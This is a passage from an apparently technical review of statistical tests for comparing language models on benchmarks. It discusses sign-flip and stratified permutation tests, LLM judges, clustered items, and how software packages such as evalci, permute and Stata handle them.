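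Their caution is reasonable if the aim is to generalize to new responses. The decisions come from 121 responses, and by the normal approximation a correlation of only 0.08 between differences on the same response would raise the p-value above 0.05. But they could still have run a test that flips all the differences on a response together, since 121 responses are plenty for that. For conclusions about these 121 responses alone, even flipping each difference separately would be defensible, because the grader judged each criterion in a separate call.

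### Two judges of the same answers

Rao and Callison-Burch used a sign-flip test to compare the answers of two research agents, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, to 65 questions about AI research. The questions have 931 grading criteria in total, but the test flips the sign of one score difference per question, which keeps all the criteria for a question together. This suits the design if the questions are unrelated.

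The result depended on which language model did the grading:

| Judge | Gemini's lead | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.027 to 0.117 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.039 | −0.025 to 0.097 | 0.219 |

Both judges rank Gemini first, but the two p-values do not show that the judges disagree about the size of its lead. The leads differ by 0.034. If the two judges' differences have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.028 for that gap, so the gap could easily be noise. A direct test would subtract one judge's difference from the other's on each question and apply a sign-flip test to the results.

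An exact test on a judge's scores shows only whether the judge scored the two systems differently, and people might still rate them equally. Arawjo finds that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that by many measures of agreement the risk is highest when the judge and human raters agree almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends estimating the judge's bias from a smaller set of human scores and correcting for it.

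### Problems, runs and fields

Rua and colleagues rank models by the efficiency of their code. To test whether the models differ at all, they shuffle the model labels within each *cell*, which is one problem in one programming language. Their statistic is the spread of the models' fitted strengths, which they recompute after each of 1,000 shuffles. Under their null hypothesis, all the models are equally efficient, so the solutions within a cell are interchangeable.

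This is the item-level null, and the design supports it for the problems they used, because each model wrote one program per cell and nothing carried over between cells. Their larger competition has 33 easy, 33 medium and 33 hard problems, and shuffling within cells already keeps each result at its own difficulty level.

To compare pairs of models, they instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, because results for the same problem in different languages are correlated. Resampling problems rather than cells reduces the number of pairs that differ significantly in speed from 53 to 42 of the 78 on the larger competition, and from 33 to 21 on a competition with only ten problems.

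The shuffle compares the models on the listed problems, while the problem-level bootstrap generalizes to new ones. To test for an overall difference on new problems, Rua and colleagues could shuffle the model labels once per problem and apply that shuffle to all seven languages. The finding on memory use in the ten-problem competition, which has a cell-level p-value of 0.02, could change most.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) treats a complete run of a benchmark as the unit of analysis. It runs two models repeatedly on the same 164 programming problems and compares the runs' success rates with the Mann–Whitney U test. The exact form of this test shuffles model labels among whole runs and compares ranks. The paper states that it assumes the runs are independent and not paired across models. The test remains valid when answers within a run affect each other, but its result does not support claims about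 other problems, because every run uses the same 164.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) applies McNemar's exact test to items that both models judged when it compares them within one academic field. For averages across fields, it resamples whole fields rather than treating items as independent trials. A sign-flip test on the seven fields in its main average would also work, and its smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.016.

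A bootstrap can also keep strata fixed. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) resamples papers within each literature review, so every resample keeps the original mix of reviews. It uses the bootstrap because its main scores, F1 and a correlation coefficient, do not suit a t-test, though a sign-flip test could also have handled both.

### Software for paired comparisons

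Chandrahas's library evalci takes a table with one row per item and model. Its paired permutation test is the sign-flip test of the item-level null. It tries every sign pattern for up to 12 items (at most 4,096 patterns) and samples patterns at random for larger benchmarks. This test is right without modification for a benchmark with difficulty strata when both models answered every item independently.

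The library also has a column for subsets, such as difficulty levels. It runs a separate comparison in each subset and then corrects for the number of comparisons. This shows whether A leads on hard items, for example, but it is not a stratified test of the overall gap.

For clustered items, evalci offers a bootstrap interval that resamples whole clusters, but Chandrahas describes no clustered sign-flip test. An analyst can build one by summing each model's scores within each cluster and running the paired test on the totals. Totals are better than averages here because they weight every item equally.

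Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, describes a "bootstrap permutation test" for large evaluations. Despite its name, the test uses no bootstrap. It swaps the two models' labels on randomly chosen examples and recomputes the difference, so it is a sign-flip test and needs no separate option for item difficulty. Mitra lists no test for clustered examples.

The p-value is described as the proportion of permuted differences that exceed the observed one. If the program follows that wording literally, it leaves out permuted differences equal to the observed one. In the ten-item example where A wins seven discordant items and B wins one, only 2 of the 256 distinct patterns give a gap strictly larger than the observed one, so the p-value would be 0.008 instead of 0.070. An analyst should check that the program counts equal differences and adds 1 for the observed data.

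Mitra recommends this test only for complex or custom scores, and suggests McNemar's test for right/wrong scores and the Wilcoxon test for graded scores that are not normally distributed. Urbano and colleagues advise against the Wilcoxon test when the question is about mean scores.

The choice between versions of McNemar's test seldom matters on large benchmarks. Kotawala compared seven close pairs of models using the normal approximation, the exact test, a compromise between them called mid-p, and a separate method, the paired bootstrap. All four methods agreed on six of the pairs.

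Arawjo's evalstats package chooses a method based on the type of score and the sample size, and it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This minimum is a sensible guard against noisy estimates, but it does not help when 200 questions concern only four passages.

### Software with a stratum option

statlab's *Stratified testing* documents functions in the Python package permute that shuffle labels within groups. The stated null is that observations within each group are exchangeable. Stata's *permute* does the same through its `strata()` option. What these programs test depends on which variable the analyst supplies as the group.

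When each model is tested on different items, the group should be the difficulty stratum. In the earlier example with eight unevenly divided items, this grouping gives a one-sided p-value of 1, while evalci's unpaired test gives 0.24.

When both models answer the same items, each item should be its own group, which gives the sign-flip test. In Stata's example, five subjects each receive ten treatments, and the command shuffles the treatments within each subject. The same command can compare ten models on one benchmark, with items as subjects and models as treatments.

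Supplying difficulty as the group for paired data is an easy mistake that breaks the pairing. Suppose the seven-to-one example has six easy items and four hard ones, and A wins all four hard items. The two ties are easy items, one that both models solve and one that both fail. Shuffling labels among all 12 easy scores and, separately, among all 8 hard scores gives a two-sided p-value of 0.028. The correct paired test gives 0.070, so the mistake makes the result significant at the 0.05 level. On most real benchmarks, the models' scores are positively correlated, and the mistake makes the p-value too large instead.

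**Items in clusters.** Supplying the passage as the group shuffles labels among the separate answers within each passage, instead of swapping the two models' labels for whole passages. A clustered test must avoid this shuffling within passages. The analyst should first reduce each passage to one total per model and then use the passage as the group.

The default two-sample statistic in permute is the raw difference in means, which is misleading when one model received more easy items. The package also offers the sum of the differences in means within strata, but this gives a stratum of five items as much influence as one of 500. An analyst who wants to use the benchmark's own weights has to supply a function. By default, permute draws 100,000 shuffles and adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value.

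Stata draws only 100 shuffles by default and computes the p-value without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. At the 5 percent level, such a test can reject a true null 5.9 percent of the time. According to Stata's documentation, the default of 100 is for convenience, and real applications will probably need more. Stata's two-sided p-value is twice the smaller one-sided p-value, which suits a signed gap between two models. The upper one-sided p-value is the appropriate one for a statistic that is large whenever models differ in any direction, such as the F statistic in Stata's example.

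### Which test fits which design

The table lists each design's guarantee and the section with its proof. "Interchangeable" refers to the item-level null unless otherwise noted.

| Design | What to permute | Guarantee | Section with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer every item, and items are independent | The two labels within each item | Exact if the models are interchangeable. Also exact for equal averages if scores are right/wrong and items are random draws from one population. | Why unequal difficulty alone does not break the paired test |
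| Both models answer every item, and items come in clusters | The two labels for a whole cluster at once | Exact if the models are interchangeable on whole clusters. Two-sided rejection at the 5% level needs at least six clusters. | Shared sources, item order and item selection |
| One session per model, in which answers affect later answers | The two whole sessions | Valid, but the two-sided p-value is always 1. Six independent pairs of sessions are the minimum for a paired test at the 5% level. | Shared sources, item order and item selection |
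| Different items, assigned at random within strata | Labels within each stratum, with each model keeping its number of items | Exact if the models are interchangeable and the assignment makes all these labellings equally likely. Equal averages alone are not enough in general. | Restricting permutations within difficulty strata |
| Different items, chosen from earlier answers | Only arrangements the selection rule could produce, weighted by their probability under the null | Exact if the weights are correct, though few arrangements may remain. Giving both models the same items, chosen from their combined scores, allows an ordinary sign-flip test if every answer has a fresh context. | Generalized permutation tests |
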